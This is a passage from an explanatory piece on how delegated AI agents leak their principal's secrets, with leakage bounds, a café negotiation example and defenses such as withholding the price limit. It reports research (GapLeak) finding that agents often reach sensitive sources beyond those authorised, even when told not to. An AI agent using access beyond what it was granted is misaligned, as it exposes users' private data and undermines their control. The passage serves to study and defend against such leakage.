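When *N* agents have the same limit ε, together they can reveal up to (2^*N* − 1)ε. Five agents that each reveal 0.1 could reveal up to 3.1 together, and the first agent's leak would count 16 times as much as the last one's.

This bound is much looser than necessary. The information in the last agent's output has two parts. The first concerns that agent's own secret and is at most ε_*N*. The second is what the output reveals about the earlier secrets to someone who already knows the last one. The second part can't exceed what the previous agent's message revealed about those secrets, because the last agent had no other source. Applying the same argument to each earlier agent gives a total of at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_*N*, under the same assumptions. For the five agents, the bound is 0.5 instead of 3.1, and each agent's leak counts equally.

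Asif and Amiri also report that when a 7-billion-parameter model answered medical questions, measured leakage rose from 0.49 in a chain of two agents to 1.05 in a chain of five. This figure is the average of what each agent's output reveals about its own secret, an amount the theorem treats as fixed. The agents in longer chains leaked more individually, so the measurement doesn't show that passing messages along amplified the leaks. Training the agents to reveal less reduced the figure for five agents to 0.14, while their success on harmless questions fell from 87% to 81%.

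Neither bound covers the café's delegate, because its secrets depend on each other and the dealer sees a long series of replies instead of one final output. When several replies concern the same secret, limiting what each one reveals on its own doesn't guarantee that the total disclosure stays below the sum of those limits. The limit has to apply to what each reply reveals beyond the earlier ones, which is what a tracker measures.

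### Telling the delegate less

A delegate can't reveal a figure it was never given. The owner could give it a provisional limit of $7,500 and tell nobody about the other $900. Even if the delegate announced its limit in the first message, the dealer could get no more than $7,500.

In this example, that simple precaution does as well as the strict version of the tracker. In both cases, the café pays $7,500 and loses the sales where the dealer's cost is between $7,500 and $8,400. The precaution doesn't require a list of links or an estimate of the dealer's beliefs.

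The owner can rescue a stalled deal by raising the limit, but this may show the dealer that the buyer's limits can change. If the delegate says on Monday that $8,000 is impossible and accepts it on Tuesday, the dealer will probably hold out longer next time. Waiting for the owner also uses up some of the 12 days.

A delegate that knows less may also judge offers badly. It would turn down a $7,900 machine that came with a warranty and installation worth $600 to the café, even though the owner would gladly pay that price. The owner can reduce this risk by having the delegate forward any offer slightly above the provisional limit to them.

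Experiments on other tasks suggest that withholding information hurts performance more on some tasks than on others. With Kimi K2.5 as the cloud planner, plan quality was 0.808 when the planner saw only PlanTwin's coarse descriptions and 0.843 when it saw everything, a difference that was not statistically significant. The loss was larger on Yuan and colleagues' mathematics problems. When the cloud model wrote a program without seeing the numbers and the user's device filled them in, 69% of answers were correct, compared with 92% when the cloud model saw the full problem. A café's delegate can arrange delivery without knowing the limit, but knowing it would help the delegate weigh a warranty against a higher price.

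The owner can withhold other facts from the delegate besides the limit. The delegate needs to know that the machine must arrive within ten days, but not that the café is about to open. It also doesn't need to know about the borrowed money, because knowing could influence every question it asks.

An agent with access to the owner's email might find the bank's letter about the loan even if the owner left the loan out of its instructions. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that browse the web for a user who provides only the information a task needs and authorises only the relevant sources. They conclude that both precautions are necessary but not sufficient, because the agent can often still reach more sensitive sources. Instructions to stay within the authorised sources helped only partly and often made the agent worse at its task. To keep the letter from the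 agent, the owner would have to remove its access to the inbox.

A compromise is to keep the true limit in a separate program that approves or rejects prices. Every answer about price would have to come from that program, so it could also keep the running account of disclosures and stop the dealer's search after the second answer. It would not receive the delegate's messages about delivery, so those would need to pass through the tracker as well.
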